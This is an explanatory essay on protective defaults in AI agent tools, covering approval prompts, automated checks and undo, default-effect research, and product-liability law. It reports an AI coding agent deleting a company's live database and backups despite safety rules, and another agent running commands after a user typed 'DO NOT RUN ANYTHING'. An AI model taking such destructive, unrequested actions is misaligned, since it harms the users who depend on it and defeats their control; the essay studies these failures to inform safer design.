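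Participants who judged every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The studies are too different to compare closely, but it may matter that Yan's participants made 18 decisions instead of dozens, and that the requests described each action in plain language, including the amount or the recipient. People may do much better than 13.6% when they are asked a few clear questions.

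### How programmers say they decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 programmers and other software workers, then surveyed 115, about how they respond to permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the survey's permission questions, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

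People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. In interviews, programmers gave some reasons for not reading carefully. One said that stopping to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast tool, and another, with three hours left before a deadline, said, "I'm not going to read anything".

Users do, however, pay more attention to some requests than others. About three-quarters of the respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Almost everyone was comfortable letting an agent read files, but 69.2% were less likely to permit a deletion and 23.4% said they would never permit one. People would therefore be more willing to think about a prompt if it appeared only for such actions.

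Users also care whether they can reverse an action. One interviewee, who is wary of deletions and prefers to do them personally, relies on backups and Git to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission requests should show whether the user can undo the action and how. Developers often have this information but seldom display it. It would let users quickly approve a deletion that sends a file to the trash and look more closely at one that bypasses it.

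Salerno and colleagues also warn designers against treating repeated approval as a preference. Someone who has clicked "allow" forty times may have been tired or in a hurry, and a tool that learned from those clicks would base a standing rule on inattentive approvals.

One person interviewed gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked for a change to one project, but the agent changed others too. Auto mode wouldn't necessarily catch this kind of overreach, because it lets edits inside the working folder run without a check. For those edits, the user depends on being able to undo them.

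### Prompt, check and undo for 1,000 actions

A rough calculation helps compare the three kinds of protection. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 990 are what the user wants and ten would do serious harm. These counts are invented, but some of the rates in the calculation come from the studies above.

- With a *prompt* before every action, the user refuses 13.6% of the harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did. She never refuses one she wants, and each answer takes five seconds.
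- An *automated check* stops 83% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the others, as in the March tests. Each wrong block costs her a minute.
- With *undo*, everything runs. She can reverse seven of the ten harmful actions and notices 80% of those in time. Each recovery takes five minutes.

| Protection | Harmful actions with lasting effects | Wanted actions blocked | User's time |
|---|---|---|---|
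| None | 10 | 0 | 0 min |
| Prompt | 8.6 | 0 | 83 min |
| Undo | 4.4 | 0 | 28 min |
| Check | 1.7 | 4 | 4 min |
| Check and undo | 0.7 | 4 | 9 min |

On these assumptions, the approval prompt performs worst of the protections and takes the most time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the testers had nothing at stake. But even if the user refused 59.6% of the harmful actions, as participants in Yan's first group did, four would still go through. To match the automated check, she would have to refuse 83% of them while answering a thousand questions.

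The effectiveness of undo depends far more on the kind of work. Undo matches the automated check only if the user notices at least 83% of the harmful actions in time and can reverse them. That is plausible for an agent that edits documents in one folder, but impossible for one that mostly sends emails or makes payments. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and an option to undo afterwards.

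When ten in 1,000 agent actions are harmful, the check wrongly blocks about one wanted action for every two harmful ones it stops. When only one in 1,000 is harmful, it blocks nearly five wanted actions for each harmful one. As agents improve and harmful actions become rarer, a larger share of the check's blocks will therefore be mistakes, even if the check stays as accurate. A developer would then need to make it more precise, or limit it to actions harmful enough to justify several false alarms.

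The calculation also treats all 1,000 actions alike, but developers can choose to ask about only some of them. If 20 are payments or messages to other people, answering questions about just those would take the user less than two minutes, and there would be few enough for her to read.

Some of Anthropic's customers already work this way, according to Vorwerck, though Anthropic presumably picked customers who like the product. The platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, uses auto mode in every session but has configured it not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto normally relies on the check but verifies each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. He weighs the time saved against what the agent might get wrong and "how catastrophic that would be".

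## How strongly defaults steer people, and whether telling them matters

Claude Code's switch to auto mode mainly affected users who had never chosen a mode. Psychologists and economists have studied for decades how people respond to preset options, mostly in choices about pensions, organ donation and shopping. They usually compare an *opt-in* form, where people get something only if they ask for it, with an *opt-out* form, where they get it unless they refuse.

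### Why people keep a preset option

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, set out three explanations, which can all be true at once.

Defaults steer people partly because changing them takes *effort*. Suppose a file tool keeps deleted files for 30 days unless the user changes a setting. If finding the setting takes five minutes, a user who would slightly prefer immediate deletion may not bother. Chile used this effect when it began requiring people who refused to be organ donors to provide a notarised statement instead of just ticking a box.

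Another reason defaults work is *implied recommendation*. The user assumes that the developer preset the bin because it is the sensible choice. This depends on trust, so defaults work less well on people who distrust whoever set them. The review *Nudgeability* describes experiments on choosing university courses, in which preselected courses had more influence when people knew that the university's administration had made the selection.

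People may also treat the preset option as a *reference point* for judging gains and losses. If the bin is already on, turning it off feels like losing a protection, and if it is off, turning it on feels like losing disk space. People weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, so they tend to keep the preset.

Jachimowicz and colleagues had two coders rate 58 sets of results for how far the default implied a recommendation, looked like the status quo, or saved effort. Defaults had more influence where they implied a recommendation or looked like the status quo. Effort made no measurable difference, but few of the experiments had varied how hard it was to switch, so this is only weak evidence that effort doesn't matter.

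A user who doesn't know a protective default exists can't treat it as a recommendation or a reference point. The default stays on because she never thinks to change it.

### The size of the effect, and the dispute over it

Jachimowicz and colleagues found that people chose an option 27 percentage points more often, on average, when it was preset. If 40 of 100 users would turn on a trash bin themselves, then with an effect of that size, 67 would keep it if it were on by default.

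The 27 points come from yes-or-no choices. To include choices about amounts, the researchers also expressed each effect as *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the spread of individual results. The average was 0.68, conventionally a medium-sized effect.

Results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed the opposite effect. Defaults worked better in consumer choices than in environmental ones. Time may matter too. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) found little or no advantage for the preset option when people had longer to decide.

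A wider dispute concerns *nudges*, changes to how choices are set up that influence people without banning options or significantly changing their financial incentives. Defaults are one kind of nudge, and reminders and simpler letters are others. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined 447 results on nudges of all kinds and found an average *d* of 0.43. It also found moderate *publication bias*, meaning that studies with positive results are more likely to be published.

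Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data and estimated an average effect of only 0.04. They did not analyse defaults separately. For the group that includes defaults and other changes to how options are arranged, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the data fitted a real average effect about as well as no effect. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate for this group was 0.23, and a real effect fitted the data about three times better than no effect.

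Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also estimated average effects near zero, but named defaults as an exception to the claim in their title.

Some nudges could still work even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) notes that the corrections assume true effects are spread symmetrically around the average. Since 91% of the published estimates were positive, this assumption implies many unpublished negative ones. The data would look much the same if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones. The largest effect in the collection, a *d* of 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days, which has little in common with a preset option on a form.

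Nudges also look weaker outside academic journals. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) compared published experiments with all the suitable trials by two US teams that test nudges for government. The published nudges raised participation by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the government ones by 1.4. The published experiments were much smaller, and DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a study without a significant result had about a 10% chance of being written up and published. Both groups exclude changes of default, so neither figure measures how well defaults work.

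| Analysis | Average effect | Does it concern defaults? |
|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | *d* = 0.68, or 27 points | Only defaults |
| Mertens and colleagues | *d* = 0.43 | Defaults and other nudges |
| Maier and colleagues | *d* = 0.04 | Same data, corrected for publication bias |
| DellaVigna and Linos, published experiments | 8.7 points | No |
| DellaVigna and Linos, government trials | 1.4 points | No |

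Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for publication bias. Their test suggested that studies with larger effects were missing, rather than smaller ones, though they warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) later reported a smaller estimate for defaults, 0.58, with a plausible range from 0.17 to 1.00. Defaults probably influence people more than most nudges, but a developer can't predict from these averages how many users will keep a particular setting.

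### When a doctor prescribes a brand name

The design of prescribing software can affect which drugs doctors choose. The University of Pennsylvania's health system wanted its doctors to prescribe more generic drugs, which contain the same active ingredients as branded ones and cost less. It initially changed the software in its internal medicine clinics to show generics first and require an extra step to reach brand names. Patel, Day and colleagues (2014) found that generic prescribing rose by 5.4 percentage points relative to family medicine clinics without the change.

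The health system later added a box labelled "dispense as written" to the prescription screen. If the doctor left it unchecked, the software prescribed the generic version, even if the doctor had picked the brand. The share of generic prescriptions rose from 75.3% to 98.4%, according to a second study by Patel, Day and colleagues (2016).

This was a before-and-after comparison, but a gradual change in doctors' habits is unlikely to explain a jump of 23 points. The comparison doesn't show how many doctors agreed with the substitution and how many overlooked the box. The later design resembles a protective default in an agent tool because the software changes a request the doctor has already made. It was also an easy case, since the two drugs have the same effect for most patients.

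### Does telling people weaken a default?

The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in 2009 that nudges of this kind "typically work best in the dark." If he was right, developers who are honest with users about a protective default would make it less effective.

*Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested whether telling people about defaults matters, using an *advance directive*, a document that records which treatments a person would want when too ill to say. University alumni and newspaper readers filled in a hypothetical one. For five treatments, such as a feeding tube, the form preset either the answer that favoured comfort or the one that favoured prolonging life. Some participants learned about the preset answers before filling in the form, and the rest learned afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing preset.

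| | Chose comfort when comfort was preset | Chose comfort when prolonging life was preset | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| First form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second form, nothing preset, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The warning seems to have weakened the default's effect without removing it. It also told people that other participants had the opposite answers preset, so they had little reason to take theirs as a recommendation. Even after people knew this, the randomly assigned answers influenced them, and still did when they answered again on a blank form.

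The default had no such influence on a more general question. More than three-quarters of people put comfort ahead of a longer life, regardless of which answer was preset. They apparently had firm views on the general aim but not on dialysis or feeding tubes. Many users of agent tools may similarly be sure that they want an old file gone but have no opinion on how long a copy should be kept.

Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, in *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), went further and told people how the default was meant to influence them. In one experiment, they offered free hot chocolate on a university campus. When no sign explained the default, everyone took whipped cream if it was preset and 6% did if it was not. When a sign explained the default and its purpose, the figures were 90% and 2%. In another experiment, 363 students chose which personal details to share on an imaginary social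 network. They shared about six of 20 items when sharing was preset and about five when it was not, and the explanation again made no difference.

Steffel and colleagues argue that people can't correct for an influence just because they know about it. A person who knows that a default may sway her still thinks first of reasons to keep it. Asking people to explain why they preferred one option or the other did weaken defaults. An agent tool's developer could do something similar during set-up by asking whether the user wants deleted files kept for 30 days or removed at once, and why. That takes time, so it makes sense only for a few important settings.

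Both studies used mostly hypothetical or trivial choices. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) used more money in *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, presetting a donation of €8 out of a €10 payment. Telling people about the default did not significantly change what they gave.

In one experiment, disclosure cut the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%, according to the review *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024). But other experiments, reported in *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022), found that people were more likely to go along with a digital default when its designers volunteered information about it.

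Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 results from 23 publications, 88% of them about defaults. On average, disclosing a nudge slightly strengthened its effect (*g* = 0.12, a measure similar to *d*). This gain is doubtful because it disappeared among the studies that also had a group without any nudge, and different corrections for publication bias gave anything from a slight loss to a moderate gain. Still, nothing in the data suggests that disclosure usually stops a default from working.

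There are other reasons to be careful with these results. Many participants did not take in what the researchers told them. In two studies that Michaelsen describes, about a third of people noticed a preselected option without being told, and fewer than 60% noticed it after a message had pointed it out. In many experiments, accepting the default also did the researchers a favour, such as answering extra questions unpaid. People who depend on researchers for payment may take a disclosure as a hint to comply. An agent's user has no such reason to please the developer and may have much more than 50 cents at stake.

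Still, given this evidence, developers have little excuse for hiding a protection. A user who reads "moved to trash, restorable for 30 days" will probably leave the trash feature on.

### Whether people think a known default is fairer

People surveyed about different policies tend to prefer the open ones. *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices* found that acceptance of a preselected, climate-friendly grocery cart depended substantially on whether shoppers would be told about it. But surveys often compare a default with something quite different, such as an information campaign, so openness may not be the only reason for the preference.

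When people make the choice themselves, results are mixed on whether telling them about a default changes how they see it. Steffel and colleagues found that disclosure changed how fair people thought a default was and how willing they were to deal with the same company again. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues found no change in how pressured or manipulated people felt. Across the studies that Bruns, Fillon and colleagues combined, disclosure had no clear effect on people's perceptions.

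The timing of disclosure seems to matter more. Michaelsen describes two experiments in which people who learned about a default after choosing thought worse of whoever had set it. Studies that told people in advance found no such effect. A user who finds 60 unsent drafts on Monday has also learned about the default too late, and she has lost more than the people in the two experiments did.

A person can also go along with a default and resent it. *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare* (Gerver, Banerjee and John, 2024) found that a nudge influenced people who had refused to be nudged, but left them worse off. A developer who measures only how many users keep a protection would count such users as successes.

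### Defaults that firms get people to abandon

In *When Nudges Fail* (2013), the legal scholar Lauren Willis describes a different weakness of defaults. A default that protects customers may not last if a company profits when they opt out.

Willis's main example is overdraft coverage at US banks. When a customer pays by debit card without enough money in the account, the bank can decline the payment for free or let it through and charge a fee, often around $35. Banks used to enrol customers in this coverage automatically. In 2010 the Federal Reserve reversed the default for cash withdrawals and one-off card payments, so that banks could charge the fee only if the customer had agreed to the coverage.

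Banks then campaigned for that agreement, and Willis shows how they used each cause of the default effect against the default. Customers could sign up by pressing a button on a cash machine, while those who did nothing kept getting letters and calls, so keeping the default took more effort than leaving it. Staff recommended the service, and advertising described the old arrangement as something the customer was about to lose, which made that arrangement the reference point.

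In a 2011 survey by the Center for Responsible Lending, which campaigns against overdraft fees, 60% of those who had signed up for overdraft coverage said they did so partly to avoid a fee for a declined card, though no such fee existed. Nearly half said they signed up partly to stop the bank from asking. Customers who overdrew their accounts most often, and so had the most to gain from the new default, were the most likely to give it up.

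Willis concludes that a protective default tends to fail when a motivated firm opposes it and can reach customers who find the decision confusing and have no settled preference. Automatic pension enrolment is different, because employers and fund managers have little reason to talk workers out of it.

The same test applies to an agent's protections. A company that charges by usage earns more if customers raise a spending cap. When the agent stops at the cap, the interface could offer a one-click increase and warn that half-finished work may be lost, while putting the option to lower the cap three menus away. The developer has less reason to push users to turn off a trash bin, unless storing the deleted files is expensive.

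Users can also abandon a protection without any encouragement, as many did with Claude Code's approval prompts. People normally stay with a default because changing it takes effort, but a default that keeps interrupting them also takes effort to keep. A trash bin requires no effort until the user needs to recover a file or permanently delete it.

### Is it wrong to steer people who don't notice?

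In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend defaults partly because they are unavoidable. A pension form must have some result if an employee leaves it blank, and a delete command must either keep a copy of what it deletes or not. Thaler and Sunstein argue that designers should therefore choose the default that leaves people better off by their own judgement, and make it easy to opt out. They add a *publicity principle*, which rules out any nudge that its designer would be unable or unwilling to defend in public.

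A developer could satisfy the principle by describing a draft-only email tool and sincerely defending it on a help page that most users never read. Michaelsen notes that several ethicists set a stricter requirement, that a sufficiently attentive person should be able to spot the individual nudge. A trash folder in plain view meets this requirement, but a tool that moves a file to the trash and reports a permanent deletion does not, because attention alone won't reveal the difference.

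The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argue in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that respecting people takes more than keeping every option open. Rational persuasion gives people reasons and lets them judge. A nudge that works through a weakness in how people decide takes away some of their control over their own evaluation, even if they could have chosen otherwise. Something always influences a choice, but Hausman and Welch deny that this makes such nudges harmless, because the presence of accidental influences doesn't justify adding deliberate ones.

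This objection is strong against a form's preset answer about a feeding tube, because the preset influences what a person comes to want. It applies less well to a hidden trash bin, because the bin doesn't affect the user's decision to delete the file. She does lose control over the result, which may matter less if she would welcome the saved copy and more if she has promised a client that his data no longer exists.

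In *Choice without awareness* (2013), Smith, Goldstein and Johnson accept that defaults can be useful, but argue that companies should consider how customers reach a decision as well as how it turns out, and should take responsibility for mistakes customers make because of misused defaults. One of their proposals, which they developed earlier in a 2009 working paper, *Smart Defaults*, is to fit the default to what is known about each customer instead of giving everyone the same one.

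An agent tool has plenty of information for setting smart defaults, which vary with the file and the user. It could keep deleted contracts for 30 days but remove temporary test files at once. It could also record that a user always empties the trash after handling a client's erasure request. But a default that varies is harder to predict, so users have to check what happened each time, which they wouldn't need to do if they knew everything went to the trash. A tool with a smart default therefore needs to report what it did more clearly than one with a fixed default.

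### A choice not yet made, and a choice already made

In almost all of these experiments, the default applies before the person has made a choice, and she can see the form and choose something else. But an agent's tool may change a request she has already made. For example, she may ask the agent to email Ariel, and the tool writes a draft instead of sending the email.

Default research can help predict whether a user will leave the draft setting on, but not whether she would accept what the tool did to a particular email. Leaving the setting on doesn't amount to approval, either. Loewenstein and colleagues assigned default answers at random and still influenced people's choices, so a developer who finds that 95% of users never change a setting has learned very little about what those users want.

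The difference depends partly on what the request leaves open. "Delete this file" doesn't specify whether to keep hidden copies, so a 30-day trash bin can reasonably count as filling a gap, at least for someone who only wants a tidy folder. "Send this email" leaves no such gap, because a draft is not a sent email. The prescription software at Pennsylvania also departed from what the doctor had selected, but the patient still got a drug with the same active ingredient, whereas Ariel gets nothing.

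The disclosure experiments have a similar limit. People who were told about a default in advance could immediately tick another box, whereas a user whose email was left as a draft can send it in time only if she finds out before the deadline. An experiment closer to her situation would have people give an agent requests they really meant, alter some of the results, and record how long people took to notice and what problems the delay caused.

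## Who is responsible when a protective default fails

After an AI agent deleted the PocketOS database in April 2026, the firm's founder blamed two of his suppliers, and many programmers blamed him.

Crane first blamed Cursor, which made the harness. Cursor's documentation described "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop an agent from altering or destroying live systems. PocketOS was using the most expensive model available and had written safety rules into its project settings, yet the agent deleted the volume. Crane also pointed to a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands. A Cursor employee had publicly acknowledged a critical bug.

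Crane thought Railway's failures were arguably worse, because they were in the design of the service and affected every customer with live data there. He also objected that Railway was encouraging customers to connect agents and had promoted its MCP server the day before the deletion. He wrote that he had contacted lawyers, and left the model's share of the responsibility for a later post.

Railway accepted some of this. Its chief executive replied on X that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Abdelwahab conceded that the API had no way to undo a deletion, and that Railway's interface had led the customer to a token with more access than the work required. But he also wrote that the API had carried out an authenticated request as it would any other, and that the agent had acted on its own interpretation of its task. He was admitting to a poor design, but not to legal liability.

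According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, many users on X thought user error could be just as much to blame, since PocketOS had given critical work to software known to depart from its instructions. Somebody copied Crane's post to a forum for users of the FreeBSD operating system, where one person asked who gives an agent enough control to delete vital data and all its backups. Another listed six copies of their own code, and a third replied that a large live database is a different matter from a code repository.

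The critics have a point about backups, because PocketOS could have kept a recent copy with another company. Their criticism about the token is weaker, because Crane didn't know what the token could do. Railway did offer tokens limited to one project, or to one environment within it. But a token for managing the live service's web domains would presumably have to work in the live environment, which also contained the database. Crane wanted a token that could only manage domains.

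### Four parties and one deletion

| Party | What it controlled | What would probably have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer (Anthropic) | How the model reacts when a task goes wrong | Training the model to ask before an unrequested deletion |
| Harness maker (Cursor) | Which commands run unchecked | Blocking commands that delete live data |
| Service (Railway) | What a delete call does and what a token allows | Applying the 48-hour bin to the API |
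| Customer (PocketOS) | Its tokens and its own copies | Keeping a recent copy elsewhere |

Any one of these steps would probably have prevented the loss, so each party can truthfully say that it also depended on the others. The car rental firms and their customers controlled none of the steps.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply. Railway does badly on this test, because it already had the bin and extended it to the API within a week. PocketOS doesn't do well either, since a regular export to another provider would have cost it little. Courts also ask what each party owed to the person who suffered the loss, and the answer depends on whether the claim concerns a product, a service or a contract.

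### When a safety device may be optional

Under US product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if nobody proves it was careless. A product has a *design defect* if its design makes it unreasonably dangerous. To decide this, New York juries weigh the product's risks against its usefulness and cost. In *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.*, the New York Court of Appeals lists seven factors to consider, including whether a safer design was available, whether the product would still work and be affordable with that design, and whether the victim could have avoided the injury by taking care. Many other states require the victim to show a *reasonable alternative design*, a feasible change that would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost.

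A manufacturer may sometimes sell the safer design as an optional extra. In the leading New York case, *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (Court of Appeals, 1999), a school bus reversed into a driver in a bus yard and severely injured her. The manufacturer had offered an alarm that sounded automatically whenever a bus went into reverse. The bus company's president had turned it down because "it screams" and residents near the yard were already complaining about noise. He told his drivers to be careful and to sound the horn instead.

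The court ruled for the manufacturer. Under the rule it laid down, the absence of an optional safety device doesn't make a product defective if three conditions hold:

1. The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and actually knows that the safety device is available.
2. There are normal uses in which the product isn't unreasonably dangerous without the device.
3. The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of doing without it, given how the buyer will use the product.

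The reasoning is that such a buyer can judge the risk better than the manufacturer. The bus company's president, unlike the manufacturer, knew that the alarm would sound all day in a yard where buses constantly had to back up. But the result was hard on the driver, who hadn't made the choice and testified that she never heard a horn. The president had replaced an automatic protection with an instruction, as people do when they tell an agent to ask before deleting anything.

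*Fasolas* shows that the person affected by a safety choice may have no part in making it. Elias Fasolas rented a small loader for two days and died when a tree came through the open front of the cab. A door kit costing $800 to $1,000 might have stopped the tree, but the rental company had bought the loader, for about $22,000, without one. A jury awarded $1 million and assigned half of the fault to the manufacturer's side. The New York Court of Appeals ordered a new trial on the manufacturer's liability because the lower courts had wrongly assumed that the exception could never apply to a product bought to be rented out. A rental company may know its customers well enough to weigh the risk for them.

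The developer of an agent product is in a similar position to the rental company. It chooses among the options a model developer or service offers, and its choice affects its users. For instance, developers who use Anthropic's software kit have to turn file checkpoints on. A developer who has read the guide and leaves them off knows about the protection, as the bus company knew about the device, but its users probably don't. By analogy, Anthropic would have a good defence, and an injured user would have to seek compensation from the developer.

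A 2006 New York case is closer to a protective default, because the device, a frame that protects a tractor's driver in a rollover, was standard and a buyer had to choose to go without it. A dealer ordered a tractor without the frame and sold it to a man who later died. The appeal court let the claim of defective design go ahead, and quoted the condition that the buyer must actually know the device is available. Another ruling, from 2009, worried defence lawyers. Mausler wrote in *New York Court Weakens Product Liability Defenses* that it may have changed the law on optional equipment and knowledgeable purchasers.

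The Cursor user who turned off delete protection to clear out duplicates, and later lost most of a project, comes close to meeting all three conditions. He knew about the protection and could judge what his files were worth. Someone who doesn't know about a protection fails the first condition, no matter how prominently the settings page lists it. The exception wouldn't help Railway, because customers who deleted volumes through the API were never offered a recycle bin that they could have declined.

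### What a missing trash bin costs, and who could sue

PocketOS would still struggle to bring a product liability claim in the United States. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, and a hosting service is harder to classify as one than a program on a disk. They also usually refuse product claims between businesses for purely financial losses, leaving the parties to rely on their contract. PocketOS's best claim would probably be that Railway broke a promise, but Railway's guide included a warning that the call deleted data permanently.

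Lawyers often test for carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of taking the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of that harm.

Suppose, using invented figures, that customers make 100,000 deletions a year through a service's API, and one in 10,000 is a mistake that costs $20,000. A bin that keeps deleted data for 48 hours would let customers reverse nine of the ten mistakes, saving $180,000. Storing the data costs a tenth of a cent per deletion, or $100 in total. In 2% of deletions, the customer thinks the deletion has failed and wastes half an hour, worth $25, which adds $50,000. The bin's total cost of $50,100 is well below the saving, so leaving it out is careless.

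If only one deletion in 100,000 is a mistake, the bin saves $18,000 on average, less than its burden. But if the service returns a clear message, such as "queued for deletion, restorable for 48 hours", and the share of confused customers falls to 0.2%, the burden drops to $5,100 and leaving out the bin is careless again. The burden includes the harm a protection does to people who meant their request, so a developer can't show that a bin would have been too burdensome by assuming it would be badly explained.

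Juries rarely do this arithmetic. The formula also doesn't account for who is harmed, even though the confused customers and the customer who loses a database are different people.

### Lost data under the EU's new product rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's own computer or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive also covers the destruction or corruption of data, including the cost of restoring it. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024).

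PocketOS couldn't have claimed under these rules even if it had been a European firm and the deletion had happened a year later, because only natural persons can claim. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner uses it privately too. A customer who arrived on Saturday to find no booking couldn't claim for a more expensive car elsewhere, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss.

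The rules fit a private user much better. Suppose a man asks an agent to tidy his laptop and it destroys the only copies of his wedding photos. He can claim what a recovery firm charges, but the photos may have no market value, and he can get money for distress only if his country's law allows it. If he is a photographer who also shows the photos to clients, he gets nothing for them under the directive.

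A trash bin can prevent such a claim. The European Parliament and Council explain that losing data doesn't automatically cause a material loss if the victim can get it back at no cost, for example from a backup. If the man can restore his photos with a click, he has probably suffered no legal damage. Developers therefore have a reason to include a bin and tell users about it, since a user who doesn't know about it may pay a recovery firm before finding it.

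To win, the man must also show that the agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the public at large is entitled to expect. Several parts of this test are relevant to protective defaults.

Warnings don't make an otherwise defective product safe. Railway's notice that its API call was permanent would therefore not have settled who was responsible, and neither would a warning about deletion in an agent's help pages.

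A manufacturer must also allow for foreseeable misuse. The European Parliament and Council give the example of machine operators who lose concentration, and a lawyer could fairly compare these operators with users who approve a dangerous command after fifty harmless ones. If the comparison holds, a confirmation prompt protects the developer less than it appears to, because the developer could foresee that users would stop reading it. No court has yet had the chance to decide this under the new rules.

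A company that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour stays liable for the harm it causes. If an agent deletes a user's photos, the company can't avoid liability by pointing out that nobody told the agent to delete them.

If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm's is, failing to do so counts towards a finding that it was defective. This rule would plausibly cover a program sold to guard files against agents. It is less clear that it covers a trash bin inside a general assistant, because people buy the assistant for other reasons.

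A later improvement doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. Without such a rule, Railway's quick extension of the bin to its API could have been treated as an admission of fault, and companies would have a reason to delay repairs. US federal courts have a comparable rule, but they may admit a later repair as evidence that the safer design was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

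Several companies can be liable for the same loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a firm that sells an agent under its own brand counts as its manufacturer, even if another company made the model. The model's developer may also be liable if the model was a defective component. The victim can claim the whole amount from either company, and the two can then divide it between themselves. A manufacturer also stays responsible for updates it controls, so one that removes a trash bin in an update can't avoid liability by arguing that the product was safe when first sold.

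The victim's fault can reduce the award, so a judge might award the man less because he kept no copy of his photos. The fault of somebody outside the supply chain, such as an attacker, doesn't reduce it. Developers who give away open-source software outside any business are exempt from liability.

Claims over lost files will often be small. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), the new product liability rules abolish the €500 that victims of property damage previously had to bear themselves. Januschewsky also reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put its bill on the directive before parliament. People generally have no rights under a directive against a private company until their country has passed a law implementing it, so Austrians may have to wait.

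The EU had planned a second directive on AI liability but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that some lawmakers want a replacement, partly because responsibility is hard to assign among the companies behind an AI system. The centrist parties disagree about this, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. For now, if an agent deletes a European firm's database, the firm must rely on its contract and on national law.

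### A chance to correct the error

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, deals directly with confirmation. It lets people cancel the effect of a mistake they made while dealing with another party's automated system if the system gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. Arizona's version is *44-7010. Effect of change or error*.

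Suppose a woman wants ten printer cartridges and types 100 into a shop's website, which accepts the order without showing it to her again. She can cancel if she promptly tells the shop about her error, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the cartridges, and hasn't used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms. It can avoid such cancellations by showing her the order and asking her to confirm it, because she then has a chance to correct the error.

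The rule therefore rewards companies for adding a confirmation screen, even if nobody reads it. A shop that lets customers cancel within an hour would also give them an opportunity to correct errors, and would probably catch more of them.

The woman is in a worse position if she orders through her own agent. If she asks for ten cartridges and the agent orders 100, no human has made an error, so this part of the rule doesn't apply. The law generally treats what a person's electronic tools do as that person's own act. She would have to rely on the older and less predictable law of mistake. The outcome is less clear if she mistypes the number in her instruction to the agent, because she made the error while dealing with her own system, not the shop's.

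Section 10 would not have helped PocketOS either. It applies only to errors by individuals, and it can cancel the legal effect of a message but cannot restore a deleted disk.

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule is in *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which was added by Assembly Bill 316. The bill became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026.

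The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The victim still has to prove the claim, because the prohibition doesn't make anybody liable. The defendant can still dispute that its AI caused the harm or that the harm was foreseeable, and can argue that others were at fault.

If the deletion led to a lawsuit in California, the California Civil Code would prevent Anthropic and Cursor from defending themselves by arguing that the agent had acted on its own. PocketOS couldn't use that defense either if one of its car rental customers sued, because it had used the agent. But Cursor could still argue that Railway should have had a trash bin, and Railway could argue that PocketOS should have kept better backups.

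### Does adding a protection increase liability?

A developer might worry that by adding a trash bin, a company makes a promise it can be sued over if the bin fails. The US doctrine of *negligent undertaking* gives this worry some basis. Someone who had no duty to protect another person, but starts to do so, must take reasonable care. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US case law, the protector is liable if their carelessness increased the risk, or if the other person was harmed by relying on the protection.

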